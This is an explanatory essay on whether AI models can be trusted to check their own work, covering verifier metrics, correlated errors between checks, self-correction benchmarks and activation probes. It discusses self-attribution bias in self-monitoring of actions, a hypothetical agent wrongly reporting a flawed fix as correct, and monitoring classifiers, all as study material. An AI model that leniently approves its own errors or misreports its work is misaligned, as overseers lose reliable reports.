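# Should an AI model be trusted to grade its own work in high-stakes deployment?

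## What it means for a model to grade its own work

Self-verification means asking an AI model to judge its own work. The models are mostly large language models, which generate text and can write code, summarise documents and, when software connects them to tools, send email or run commands. A model that carries out a task through such tools is called an agent. Developers like self-verification because it is cheap, requiring only one more request to a model that is already running instead of a second system or an expert on call. Work that gets a good grade may be released to a user, while work that gets a bad one may go back for another attempt or on to a person.

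### Three self-checks

Software teams usually propose a change to shared code as a "pull request", which a colleague reads before the change goes into the product. The code-hosting company GitHub sells an agent that writes such changes unattended. Before opening a pull request, the agent runs GitHub's automated reviewer on its own change and revises the code in response to the comments. It then asks a person to review the result. GitHub (2026) also lets the reviewer run automatically on pull requests opened by bots, including its own agent. Customers can choose the model that drives the coding agent, so the writer and reviewer may or may not be the same model.

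*Accurate discharge summary generation using fine tuned large language models* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype for a thyroid surgery department in China, in which a model checks its own work without an outside evaluator. The model drafts the discharge summary, which tells the next doctor what happened during a patient's hospital stay. Software then splits the patient's record into segments and gives each one to the model along with the draft, and the model adds any details the draft is missing. Finally, the model checks the summary against the whole record. The process repeats until the model judges the summary complete, for at most three rounds.

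In the last case, the model reviews an action. An assistant with access to a company's email is about to forward a document to an outside address, and the software prompts the same model to rate the risk from 0 to 10 before the message is sent. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues study this kind of self-monitoring in *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026). Some products avoid it. In Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, an automated check now replaces the user's approval of each action by default on several plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes that check as a classifier, a model separate from the agent that allows or blocks each command.

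The model that produces the work is the generator. The verifier judges the work, and can be the same model, another model, a program or a person. In self-verification, the generator and verifier are the same model. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this: a "solver" turns a problem into a solution, and a verifier takes the problem and the solution and returns 1 (accept) or 0 (reject). Many verifiers return a score instead. In the version Phalod (2026) tests in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, the model sees its own answer and has to reply True or False, and the score is the probability it gives to "True". Whoever deploys the system then sets the score above which work passes.

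### How far the verifier stands from the generator

"The model checked it" can describe quite different arrangements. From least to most separate, they are:

1. Same reply. The model writes the work and grades it in a single response.
2. Later turn. The model finishes the work, and a follow-up question in the same conversation asks for a check.
3. Fresh context. A new session of the same model receives the work, but not the conversation that produced it.
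4. Different model. This is cross-model review, usually by another developer's model. Lu and colleagues treat a relative from the same model family as a case of its own, closer to self-verification.
5. A program that runs the work, such as a test suite.
6. A person.

A model that checks its work in a later turn still sees everything it wrote about that work, including its explanation of why the work is right. *Models should verify each other*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, warns that the original diagnosis then anchors the second look. A fresh context removes that diagnosis. Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide for Claude Code users, recommends a reviewer that sees only the changed lines and the criteria for judging them, not the reasoning behind the change. But the reviewer is still the same model with the same training. Another developer's model has been trained differently, although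 both may have learned the same mistake from the same public text.

A program that runs the code and reports pass or fail is separate in another way, because a persuasive explanation can't change the result. Claude Code users can set up a script that stops the agent from finishing until the check passes, though the software lets the agent finish after eight blocks in a row. But a test covers only what its author thought of, and the author is often the same model that wrote the code.

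People come last on the list because they share neither the model's conversation nor its training, and because institutions hold them responsible. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of official guidance on AI note-taking in medicine, cites Manitoba's medical regulator, which requires its registered professionals to "verify and validate" generated content before it enters a patient's record. Someone used to good drafts may still sign without reading closely, a tendency known as automation bias. The list's order therefore reflects how little each verifier shares with the generator, not how many errors each arrangement catches.

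### Measuring a verifier

In a hypothetical example, a model produces 100 outputs, 80 right and 20 wrong, and a verifier gives each one a confidence of 0.9, 0.7 or 0.3.

| Verifier's confidence | Right outputs | Wrong outputs | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 63 | 7 | 90% |
| 0.7 | 14 | 6 | 70% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 7 | 30% |
| All | 80 | 20 | 80% |

At a threshold of 0.7, the top two rows pass. The verifier approves 13 of the 20 wrong outputs, a false acceptance rate of 65%, and rejects 3 of the 80 right outputs, a false rejection rate of just under 4%. (Research papers mostly call these the false positive rate and the false negative rate.) Moving the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other. At 0.9, false acceptance falls to 7 in 20, or 35%, and false rejection rises to 17 in 80, or 21%.

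The false acceptance rate is easy to confuse with the share of approved work that is wrong. At the 0.7 threshold, that share is 13 out of 90, or about 14%, while the false acceptance rate is 65%. The share is so much lower because most of the work was right before anyone checked it. Overall accuracy makes a verifier look better than it is for the same reason. The verifier in the table is 84% accurate, but one that approved all 100 outputs unread would still be 80% accurate. Only the false acceptance rate, which would be 100% for that second verifier, shows that it is rubber-stamping the work.

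Discrimination is a measure that does not depend on the threshold. It describes how well the scores separate right work from wrong, and the usual statistic is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The name is worse than the idea. Draw one right output and one wrong output at random: AUROC is the probability that the right one has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) gives the formula, where C⁺ is the score of a right answer and C⁻ that of a wrong one:

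AUROC = P(C⁺ > C⁻) + ½ P(C⁺ = C⁻)

The table contains 80 × 20 = 1,600 such pairs. The right output scores higher in 917 of them and ties in 546. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (917 + 273) / 1,600, or about 0.74. Random scoring would give about 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

Calibration measures how closely stated confidence matches the actual rate of success. The invented verifier is perfectly calibrated, since exactly 90% of the 70 outputs it scored at 0.9 are right and the other two rows match as well. Yet it lets through 13 of 20 errors at the lower threshold. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) give the extreme case of a model that attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. It has perfect calibration and no discrimination. Conversely, halving every score in the table would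 make the stated confidences badly wrong but leave AUROC at 0.74, because the order would not change. A vendor's claim that a model is "well calibrated" therefore doesn't establish whether its self-check can pick out the bad work.

### What makes a deployment high-stakes

A deployment is high-stakes if errors do serious harm, are hard to reverse, or if someone acts on the work before anyone else looks at it. Anthropic grades the harm that a coding agent can do on a scale where overwriting a scratch file on one machine scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. The stakes depend on whether someone reviews the work before it is used, as well as on its subject matter. A discharge summary that a ward doctor corrects before signing carries less risk than the same text sent straight to the pharmacy.

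In these settings false acceptance usually matters more than false rejection, partly because a false rejection leads to another look, while a false acceptance ends the checking. When the Claude Code classifier blocks a harmless command, for example, the agent tries another route or asks the user, and after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking a person for approval. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verification Mirage* that if the generator uses the verdict as feedback, a wrong approval also becomes a reason to leave the error in place.

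The other part is how much harm each kind of error does. Let A be the harm from approving a wrong output and R the harm from rejecting a right one. If an output has probability p of being right, approving it does (1 − p) × A harm on average, and rejecting it does p × R. Approval does less harm only when p is greater than A / (A + R). If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 0.5, and the top two rows of the table pass. If a wrong approval does a hundred times as much harm as a needless rejection, the threshold rises to about 0.99 and no row passes, not even the outputs scored at 0.9. Such a verifier could still help decide what a person should read first, but it could not release anything by itself. The calculation also relies on calibrated scores, since the verifier would let the wrong work through if outputs scored at 0.99 were right only 90% of the time.

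Accepting a wrong answer is usually worse than rejecting a correct one, but withholding a correct warning about a drug can injure a patient as surely as passing a false one. A verifier that rejects everything has a false acceptance rate of zero, but it is useless. According to Anthropic's guide, a reviewer told to look for gaps will tend to report some even in sound work, and trying to fix all of them produces needless code.

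### Leniency and shared error

An example adapted from the UT Austin slides can show two different reasons a model might approve its own mistake. A web service with many client companies stores ready-made results in a cache, filed under each user's number. Two companies each have a user 7, so one company's user sees the other's data. Suppose an agent assigned to fix this edits the code, adds a test, sees the tests pass and reports that the fix is correct, but the two users' results still collide in the cache.

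One possibility is that the model would have spotted the collision in someone else's code but grades this code more leniently because the conversation presents it as the model's own. Khullar and colleagues call this self-attribution bias, the tendency to rate the same action as more correct or less risky when it appears to be the model's own. They distinguish it from self-preference, where a model picks its own answer over another's, because that choice may be justified when its own answer is better.

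The other possibility is shared error. The model may assume that user numbers are unique across all the companies. If so, the fix, the test with users 7 and 8, and the model's check of its work all rely on that assumption. The model then misses the mistake because it lacks the information that would reveal it, not because it favours its own work.

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) draws much the same distinction, between a model that cannot correct an error and one that could but does not, and stresses that the remedies differ. Missing knowledge calls for a more capable model, while unused knowledge calls for different training or a different way of asking. A fresh context is a remedy of the second kind. It removes the signs of authorship and the earlier justification, so it might cure leniency, but it adds no facts about user numbers. A new context is "not automatically smarter", according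 to lecture notes from UT Austin. To catch the shared error, the service needs a verifier with information the generator lacked, perhaps a test by another author in which two companies both have a user 7, or an engineer who knows how the numbers are assigned.

Not every mistake falls under one of these headings. Phalod distinguishes passing slips in reasoning from systematic misconceptions. A model has the best chance of catching its own mistake when the mistake is a slip, because it may well not slip in the same place twice. Self-checking also works better when checking is easier than solving. Jin and colleagues give the example of an equation, which may take several steps to solve but only one substitution to check. Questions about medical scans often have no such shortcut. To confirm that a shadow lies in the left lung, the verifier has to read the image again, which is the task the generator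 has just failed, and it may read the image the same way even if the first answer is hidden.

Sometimes the verifier lacks knowledge because nobody gave it the information. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* recounts a rehabilitation clinician's complaint about an AI-written discharge summary. The summary read well and listed the drugs the patient had started, but it did not explain why the hospital had chosen an unusual combination of painkillers or say whether the patient had ever had a seizure. Nothing in the text was visibly wrong. Even an impartial reviewer with only the summary could at most notice that these details were missing, and would need the source records to fill them in.

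Leniency and shared error can look identical from outside, since in both cases a model approves its own bad work. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, propose a way to distinguish them when a model judges its own answer against another model's. They take questions the judge got wrong, replace its answer with an equally wrong one from a different model, and ask it to judge again. They count as favouritism only the extra credit the judge gives its own answer over the substitute. If it votes for the substitute just as readily, the problem is its understanding of the question, and hiding who wrote the work will not help.

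## How much protection a second check can give

A wrong draft that passes does the same damage whether the verifier was lenient or made the same error as the model. Suppose a model writes 1,000 drafts, and 100 of them are wrong. A check that misses 60% of the wrong drafts and rejects 5% of the right ones would pass 60 wrong drafts and 855 right ones, 915 in all. The check would therefore lower the share of wrong drafts from 10% to 6.6%.

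The check rejects 40 wrong drafts and 45 right ones, so slightly more than half of its rejections are false alarms. That proportion depends heavily on how often the generator is wrong. If only 10 of the 1,000 drafts were wrong, the same check would catch 4 of them and reject about 50 right ones, so about 93% of its rejections would be false alarms. With so few real errors to find, a person reviewing the rejected drafts might well start approving them without checking carefully.

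### Adding a second check

Suppose a second check with the same 60% miss rate also reads every draft, and a draft is released only if both checks approve it. If their misses are independent, the second check misses 60% of the 60 wrong drafts that got past the first, so 36 are released. If both checks miss exactly the same drafts, all 60 are released.

Most pairs fall somewhere between, and the correlation coefficient ρ measures where. Give each wrong draft a 1 if a check misses it and a 0 if the check catches it, which produces one column of scores per check. A column with average m has standard deviation √(m(1 − m)). The covariance of the two columns is ρ times the product of their standard deviations, and adding it to the product of their averages gives the share of wrong drafts that both checks miss:

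joint miss rate = m₁m₂ + ρ·√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula for two language models that judge the same claims. When both models have a miss rate of 0.6, the formula reduces to 0.36 + 0.24ρ.

| Correlation of misses (ρ) | Joint miss rate | Wrong drafts that survive | Caught only by the second check |
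|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 36 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 48 | 12 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 60 | 0 |

Adding a second check can also increase the number of correct drafts rejected. Each check rejects 45 correct drafts, so together they reject at least 45, and as many as 90 if they reject entirely different ones.

Low accuracy in the second check can cancel out the benefit of low correlation. If the second check's misses are fully independent of the first's but it misses 80% of wrong drafts, 48 of 100 wrong drafts survive both checks (0.6 × 0.8), exactly as many as with the more accurate check at a correlation of 0.5.

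Often nobody knows the correlation. The miss rates alone still set limits on the overlap, which statisticians call the Fréchet bounds:

max(0, m₁ + m₂ − 1) ≤ joint miss rate ≤ min(m₁, m₂)

The upper limit holds because any wrong draft that both checks miss is also missed by the better one. For the lower limit, two checks that each catch 40 of the 100 wrong drafts can catch at most 80 between them, so at least 20 get past both. The pair in the example can therefore let through between 20 and 60 wrong drafts.

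When both checkers are good, the joint miss rate varies over a narrower range, but similarity between the checkers raises it by a larger factor. Gorbett and colleagues consider two checkers with error rates of 10% and 5%. If their misses were independent, 0.5% of the wrong claims would go undetected. With complete overlap, 5% would, ten times as many. For the two poor checks, complete overlap less than doubled the number of undetected wrong claims. A correlation of 0.25, about what Gorbett and colleagues measured between the text verdicts of open-weight models, would raise the good pair's joint miss rate from 0.5% to about 2.1%. A team that multiplies two low miss rates can therefore badly underestimate the joint miss rate, even when both rates are accurate.

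The upper bound is low when one check is good. If that check misses only 2 of the 100 wrong drafts, at most 2 can get past both checks, however similar the two are. So it matters a great deal whether a check that good exists for the work being graded.

### When checking is easier than producing

People usually expect a second check to help because checking an answer tends to take less work than finding it. A model asked to solve x³ − 4x² + x + 6 = 0 has to factor the equation or search for a root. A verifier can test the proposed root by substitution, without knowing how to solve a cubic. If the model proposes x = 3, the verifier computes 27 − 36 + 3 + 6 = 0 and accepts the answer. If it proposes x = 4, the sum is 10 and the verifier rejects it.

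Computer scientists have a general version of this asymmetry. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, such as a completed Sudoku grid. Most researchers believe that a computer cannot solve all of these problems quickly, though nobody has proved it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) distinguishes this computational gap from a factual one, the difference between recalling a name and recognising it in a list. Either gap could let a model catch its own error. But the computational argument is about how running time grows with the size of a problem, so it doesn't guarantee that a language model will do the substitution correctly.

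The number of acceptable answers also affects how hard checking is. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) considers the case where only one answer is right. Anyone who can produce that answer can check a proposed one by comparing the two, but someone who can only check answers may have to try an enormous number of candidates to find it. When many answers are acceptable, the paper explains, checking an answer can be harder than producing one. For example, it is easy to write down two networks with different structures by giving them different numbers of links, but deciding whether two arbitrary networks have the same structure can be hard. A discharge summary likewise has many usable versions, and a verifier has to judge whichever one it receives.

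A verifier can check the solution to an equation by substituting it back in, but it can't do this with a reading of a chest X-ray. It can only read the image again and compare the two readings. If the model misread the image because a shadow in the left lung was faint, the same faintness can mislead the second reading. Jin and colleagues found that when models answered a question again without seeing their first answer, they usually repeated their error or gave an answer compatible with it.

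A fast check may cover only part of what matters. Substituting x = 3 into an equation confirms that 3 is a root, but if the question asked for every root, it does not reveal that 2 and −1 are missing. Similarly, one pass through a sorted list confirms that the items are in order, but a program that dropped half of them would also pass. Checking that no items are missing takes about as much work as sorting, unless the program also records where each item came from, which makes this check quick too. The producer of a piece of work can thus make it easier to check by supplying evidence, provided the verifier tests that evidence instead of trusting it.

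The argument therefore holds when a short test can check the answer without solving the problem again, the test covers what the user needs, and the verifier has the material to run it and bases its verdict on the result. Under those conditions a model may check its own work well, because the test can have a low miss rate even if the model would repeat its original mistake. Otherwise, a second opinion helps only to the extent that its errors differ from those of the first. Using a verifier that did not produce the original answer seems an obvious way to make the errors differ.

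### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Software engineers tried using programs to check each other long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification without consulting each other. The programs run side by side, and a voter takes the majority result. The Airbus A310 had two programs for its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much. The case for very high reliability assumed that the programs would fail independently. If each program fails on one input in a thousand, two independent programs should fail together on one in a million.

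Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 versions of a program for a simplified anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar points whether to launch an interceptor. The instructors told them not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random test cases, and each got a different set so that the screening would not filter out common faults. All 27 then ran on the same million inputs. A version counted as failing on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a carefully tested reference program.

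Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Being taught at the same university doesn't explain the common faults the researchers found in a preliminary analysis, because all of them involved programs from both universities.

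One of those faults was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, the angle at one point between the other two is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Because their algorithms differed, the mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, but the first failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson thought that none of the shared faults came from a flaw in the specification. They suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, or that testing removes the mistakes particular to one program and leaves the shared ones.

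Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming at UCLA, and three of his former students objected that the students in the experiment had worked casually, on a small problem, with too little testing. A UCLA study with stricter methods had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA study had counted identical faults but never tested whether programs failed together, which can happen even when their faults differ. They added that a NASA-led group, which included one of the critics, had tested 20 programs written by a method close to UCLA's and had also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently. This is a strong answer to the complaint about method, but the complaint about scale has more force, since the longest of the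 experiment's 27 programs had about a thousand lines and the original paper limits its conclusion to the one problem tested.

Voting among several programs may still be worth the money even if their failures are correlated. Hatton (1997) argued in *N-version Design vs. One Good Version* that several ordinary programs are better than a single excellent one, especially where failure has serious consequences. The 1986 data partly support him. According to Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, a single program failed on about 700 inputs per million on average, while a majority vote among three failed on about 37, a nineteenfold improvement. If the failures had been fully independent, the vote would have failed on about 1. In the NASA data, however, the improvement ranged from about twofold to 64-fold depending on the test conditions, and Littlewood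 and colleagues concluded that nobody can count on diversity being worth the money in a particular case.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the exercise with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the original specification to agents from several developers and tested the 48 programs that passed the screening. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, against about 115 expected. Having the programs vote in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but more than half of all the failures before voting came from one very bad program, which was easily outvoted. The most common shared fault was computing the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them. Using another programming language or another company's agent often made no difference to which inputs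 a program failed on.

### Why separate checkers miss the same things

Programs' failures can be correlated even when their programmers had no contact and were educated differently. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) explains why with a model by Eckhardt and Lee in which some inputs are harder than others for everybody. The same reasoning applies to the 100 wrong drafts. Suppose 50 contain obvious errors, which each check misses 30% of the time, and 50 contain subtle ones, which each misses 90% of the time. The average miss rate is still 60%. If the two checks err independently on any given draft, both miss 9% of the obvious errors and 81% of the subtle ones. That leaves 45 wrong drafts undetected instead of 36, a correlation of 0.375 between checks that share only the difficulty of the task.

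A second check gives more protection if it tends to miss different errors from the first. Suppose it were good at exactly the errors the first tends to miss, and missed 90% of the obvious ones and 30% of the subtle ones. Both checks would then miss 27% of each kind, and only 27 drafts would get past both, fewer than if the checks were independent. Littlewood and colleagues show that such negative correlation is mathematically possible, but they saw no way to justify assuming it in a real system. It seems safe to make the more modest claim that checks using different methods should share fewer misses than repetitions of one method, as long as the change of method doesn't make them much less accurate.

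### What has to be measured

Theory gives the formula but not the numbers to put in it. Littlewood and colleagues write that dependence between failures "cannot simply be assumed, but must be measured". Measuring it requires knowing which drafts are wrong and recording which of those each check missed. Counting how often two checks agree is not enough, because they also agree when both approve the same mistake.

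Counting joint misses, the errors that both checkers miss, requires a large audit. At a 10% error rate, an auditor has to review about 1,000 drafts to find 100 wrong ones, which is barely enough to tell 36 joint misses from 48. If the checkers miss 10% and 5% of errors, independence predicts an average of only 0.5 joint misses in 100 wrong drafts. Even if the auditor found none, the joint miss rate could still be nearly 3% at 95% confidence. The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence at the reliability life-critical software demands.

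Old measurements also become inaccurate when the generator changes. If a new version stops making the obvious errors in the example but still makes the subtle ones, each check's miss rate rises from 60% to 90%, even though neither check has changed.

Some shared errors can be detected without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" with "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them. If two models both accept both claims, they share that error, so their shared error rate is at least the fraction of pairs where this happens. In their illustration, two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one. The method detects those 6 shared errors but misses the other 4, where both models accept only the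 false claim, because nobody can distinguish that from two correct verdicts without knowing the right answer.

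## Benchmark tests of whether models find their own mistakes

Benchmarks are standard sets of test questions with answer keys, so researchers can use them to count the errors that a model misses in its own work. Using benchmarks, Kadavath and colleagues found in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that models can sometimes judge their own answers. In 2023, Madaan and colleagues reported gains from *Self-Refine*, a procedure in which a model answers, criticises its answer and rewrites it. But *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023, published 2024) found that models became less accurate on reasoning tasks when they reconsidered their answers without outside feedback. Some of the earlier gains had depended on using the answer key to show the model when to revise.

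Kamoi and colleagues (2024) reviewed the field in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and concluded that models failed to correct themselves mainly because they often could not tell which of their answers were wrong. Tyen and colleagues (2024) similarly found that models were poor at finding a mistake in a chain of reasoning but could correct it once shown where it was. Since then, researchers have learned more about which tasks benefit from a second look, and several groups have trained models to check themselves.

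### When a second look helps

Reconsidering an answer should help most when the answer is easy to check. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues tested this in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) with SAT, a puzzle that asks for true-or-false values satisfying a list of logical conditions. A proposed solution is quick to check, like a completed Sudoku grid. Their other tasks included BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. Each model answered and then reconsidered its answer without outside help. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after.

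| Model | SAT, before | SAT, after | BBEH multiple choice, before | BBEH multiple choice, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6 | 65.0 | 27.8 | 26.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 | 93.6 | 35.0 | 34.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 | 92.7 | 39.0 | 42.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 | 82.9 | 42.0 | 47.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 97.0 | 100 | 84.0 | 85.1 |

On SAT, revision turned a right answer into a wrong one on at most 2.1% of questions. On BBEH, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected a wrong answer on 12.75% of questions but replaced a right answer with a wrong one on 13.25%, losing more than a third of the answers it originally had right. SAT is only one task, but a similar pattern appeared within BBEH, where revision tended to help more on the types of problem that two other models rated as easier to check (a correlation of 0.65).

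How good the model was to begin with also matters. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives the arithmetic. If a is the share of answers that are right at first, r the share of wrong answers that revision fixes and h the share of right answers that it spoils, then:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × r − a × h

On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, Llama 3.1 70B answered 89.3% correctly at the first attempt. Revision corrected 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled only 5.4% of its right ones, but accuracy still fell by 1.1 points because it had far more right answers to spoil. At those rates, revision raises accuracy only if a model starts below about 87%.

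Zhang surveyed 29 open-weight models. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on school mathematics problems and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. The procedure varied between models, so the counts are only a rough guide. In a more controlled comparison of 11 models on BoolQ, all five wordings of the request to revise lowered average accuracy, and a neutral wording lowered it the least.

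### Judging a finished answer

A system that only has to decide whether to release an answer needs a score, not a revision. Phalod tested the True-or-False self-check on five small open-weight models and compared it with a score that requires no extra computation, the average probability the model gave to the words of its answer. For Qwen2.5-7B on ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, the self-check had an AUROC of 0.886, while the average probability had 0.555, barely better than chance.

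Results were much less stable on TruthfulQA, whose questions target popular misconceptions. Qwen2.5-7B improved only from 0.593 to 0.667. TinyLlama fell from 0.562 to 0.363, so its wrong answers usually scored higher than its right ones. A smaller Qwen model scored 0.548 or 0.620 depending on how Phalod worded the check. One plausible reason is that a model repeats its error when it checks its own answer, though two benchmarks can't establish that. Summing the probabilities of the words instead of averaging them often scored better than the self-check on TruthfulQA, again with no extra computation.

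If one self-check is unreliable, a developer might run it many times and average the scores. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) examines how much this can help. The paper considers a right and a wrong solution by the same model, and splits p, the probability that the model scores the wrong one higher, into a systematic part, p², and a random part, p(1 − p). Averaging removes only the random part. Averaging many rounds will therefore usually put the right solution first if p is 0.3 for a single round, but the wrong one first if p is 0.7.

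Buvanesh and colleagues had Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B each pick the best of 128 of their own solutions to mathematics, coding and puzzle problems. With more scoring, the random part of the ranking error generally shrank, while the systematic part fell at first and then levelled off. They estimate that the systematic part would eventually account for 91% to 99% of the error. Scoring solutions in random groups of four worked better than scoring them one at a time. Even so, the share of problems where the model picked a correct solution was on average 14.3 percentage points below the share where at least one of the 128 was correct.

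### Finding the faulty step

A model can't tell what to fix from a verdict on its whole answer. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had eight open-weight models reason in separate, numbered steps. If a model judged its answer wrong, it named the first faulty step. Software then deleted that step and everything after it, and the model continued from there.

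The researchers first used an answer key to select the wrong answers, so that the test measured only the search for the faulty step. When the reasoning was numbered, models cut it at or before the first error in 36% to 90% of attempts, depending on the model, compared with 17% to 67% when it was unnumbered. Restarting from reasoning with no error left in it was 2.7 times as likely to produce a right answer as restarting from reasoning that still contained one. A consensus of three Claude models determined where the first error lay, so the comparison between the two formats is more trustworthy than the percentages.

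Without the answer key, the models had to decide which answers to reopen. Over all these checks, they flagged 75.7% of wrong answers and approved 74.9% of right ones. In later rounds, they caught more of the wrong answers but approved far fewer of the right ones. This may be partly a selection effect, since right answers that the model recognises leave the loop and the harder cases stay. Overall, the procedure fixed 10.8% of the answers that were wrong at first and made 3.9% of the right ones wrong. By Zhang's formula, a model with those rates improves only if its initial accuracy is below about 73%.

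In a separate comparison, hiding the answer helped a little. The models wrote questions about the facts and calculations behind an answer, answered the questions without seeing it, and then compared their responses with the original answer. The share of wrong answers they caught rose by four percentage points, and they didn't reject more right ones.

Another way to separate detection from repair is to have an ordinary program find the errors. In *Catch It Where It Happens*, Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026) connected three open-weight models to algebra software that tests each equation as the model writes it. If the two sides of an equation differ, the software deletes what follows, inserts a note with both values and lets the model continue. Accuracy on 2,700 problems rose from 62.4% to 68.0% for the best model and by 1.4 and 3.0 points for the others. Nearly all the gain came from answers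 in which the program had found an error. The models could therefore repair some mistakes they had not caught unaided, as Kamoi and colleagues would have predicted. If the algebra is correct, the program can't detect that a model has misread the question or chosen the wrong method.

Models trained to reason at length often double-check their work without being asked, writing something like "let me verify that" partway through. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, collected such reasoning from four models on mathematics problems and used GPT-5 to label the steps. About 85% to 95% of the double-checks only confirmed the earlier result. Models also reflected on their work more often in an easier set of problems than in harder competition problems, so frequent visible checking does not show that a model has found the difficult part. Long and colleagues cut output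 length by up to 20.3%, with about the same accuracy, by suppressing double-checks that past examples suggested were unnecessary.

The model may have confirmed a high share of its steps because most of them were right. Only the share of wrong steps it approved could show whether it was approving its work without properly checking it.

### What a model's activations reveal

A model's verdict may leave out information the model has about an error. Researchers look for this information in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict something about the model's behaviour from these activations.

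Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, tested Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, on 7,227 trivia questions. It answered 75.5% correctly. When later shown each answer again and asked whether it was correct, the model marked 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones as correct. Keeping only the answers marked correct would lower the share of wrong answers from 24.5% to about 18%.

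The probe read the activations at the line break right after the answer. A language model processes text in order, so these activations can't depend on the later request to check the answer. Still, the probe predicted whether the model would approve or reject its answer with an AUROC of 0.986. The best prediction that combined the model's stated confidence, its word probabilities and the answer key reached 0.908. The activations also appear to affect the verdict. When the researchers scrambled the model's internal representation of the answer, the model could no longer detect errors, and restoring only the activations at the line break brought back about 74% of that ability.

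The probe's score of 0.986 shows that the model has largely settled its verdict before anyone asks for it, and that its stated confidence expresses only part of the evaluation behind that verdict. It does not show that the model detects its wrong answers without reporting them. The score measures how well the probe predicts the model's verdict, which approves two thirds of the errors, so a probe that predicted it perfectly would approve them too.

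The errors that the model tried to fix provide better evidence of unreported knowledge. When it changed a wrong answer, the new one was right only about a third of the time, and neither its stated confidence nor the strength of its verdict predicted which changes would succeed. The probe predicted this weakly for Gemma, with an AUROC of 0.614 against 0.475 for the other signals combined. The gap was larger for Qwen 2.5 7B, at 0.774 against 0.568. So a model can contain some information about whether it can correct an error, even when its own reports leave that information out. A developer who can read the activations might use it to decide when a second attempt is worthwhile, but a customer who sees only the text can't.

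### Training a model to check itself

A model that learns only to solve problems may not become much better at checking them. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, therefore trained three small Qwen2.5 models on checking directly. Each round of training has five steps:

1. The model answers a batch of mathematics problems several times each.
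2. A program compares each final answer with the answer key and labels it right or wrong.
3. Software discards garbled or overlong answers and any problem that the model got wrong every time. From the rest it picks equal numbers of right and wrong answers, spread across many problems.
4. The model sees each problem with one of its own answers and judges whether the answer is correct. It makes several attempts at this judgment, and each one that matches the label earns a reward.
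5. The training algorithm compares the rewards for the same item and adjusts the model to make the better-than-average attempts more likely.

The equal numbers in the third step keep the model from earning most of the rewards by approving everything. Taking new answers in every round also keeps the training focused on the mistakes the model currently makes.

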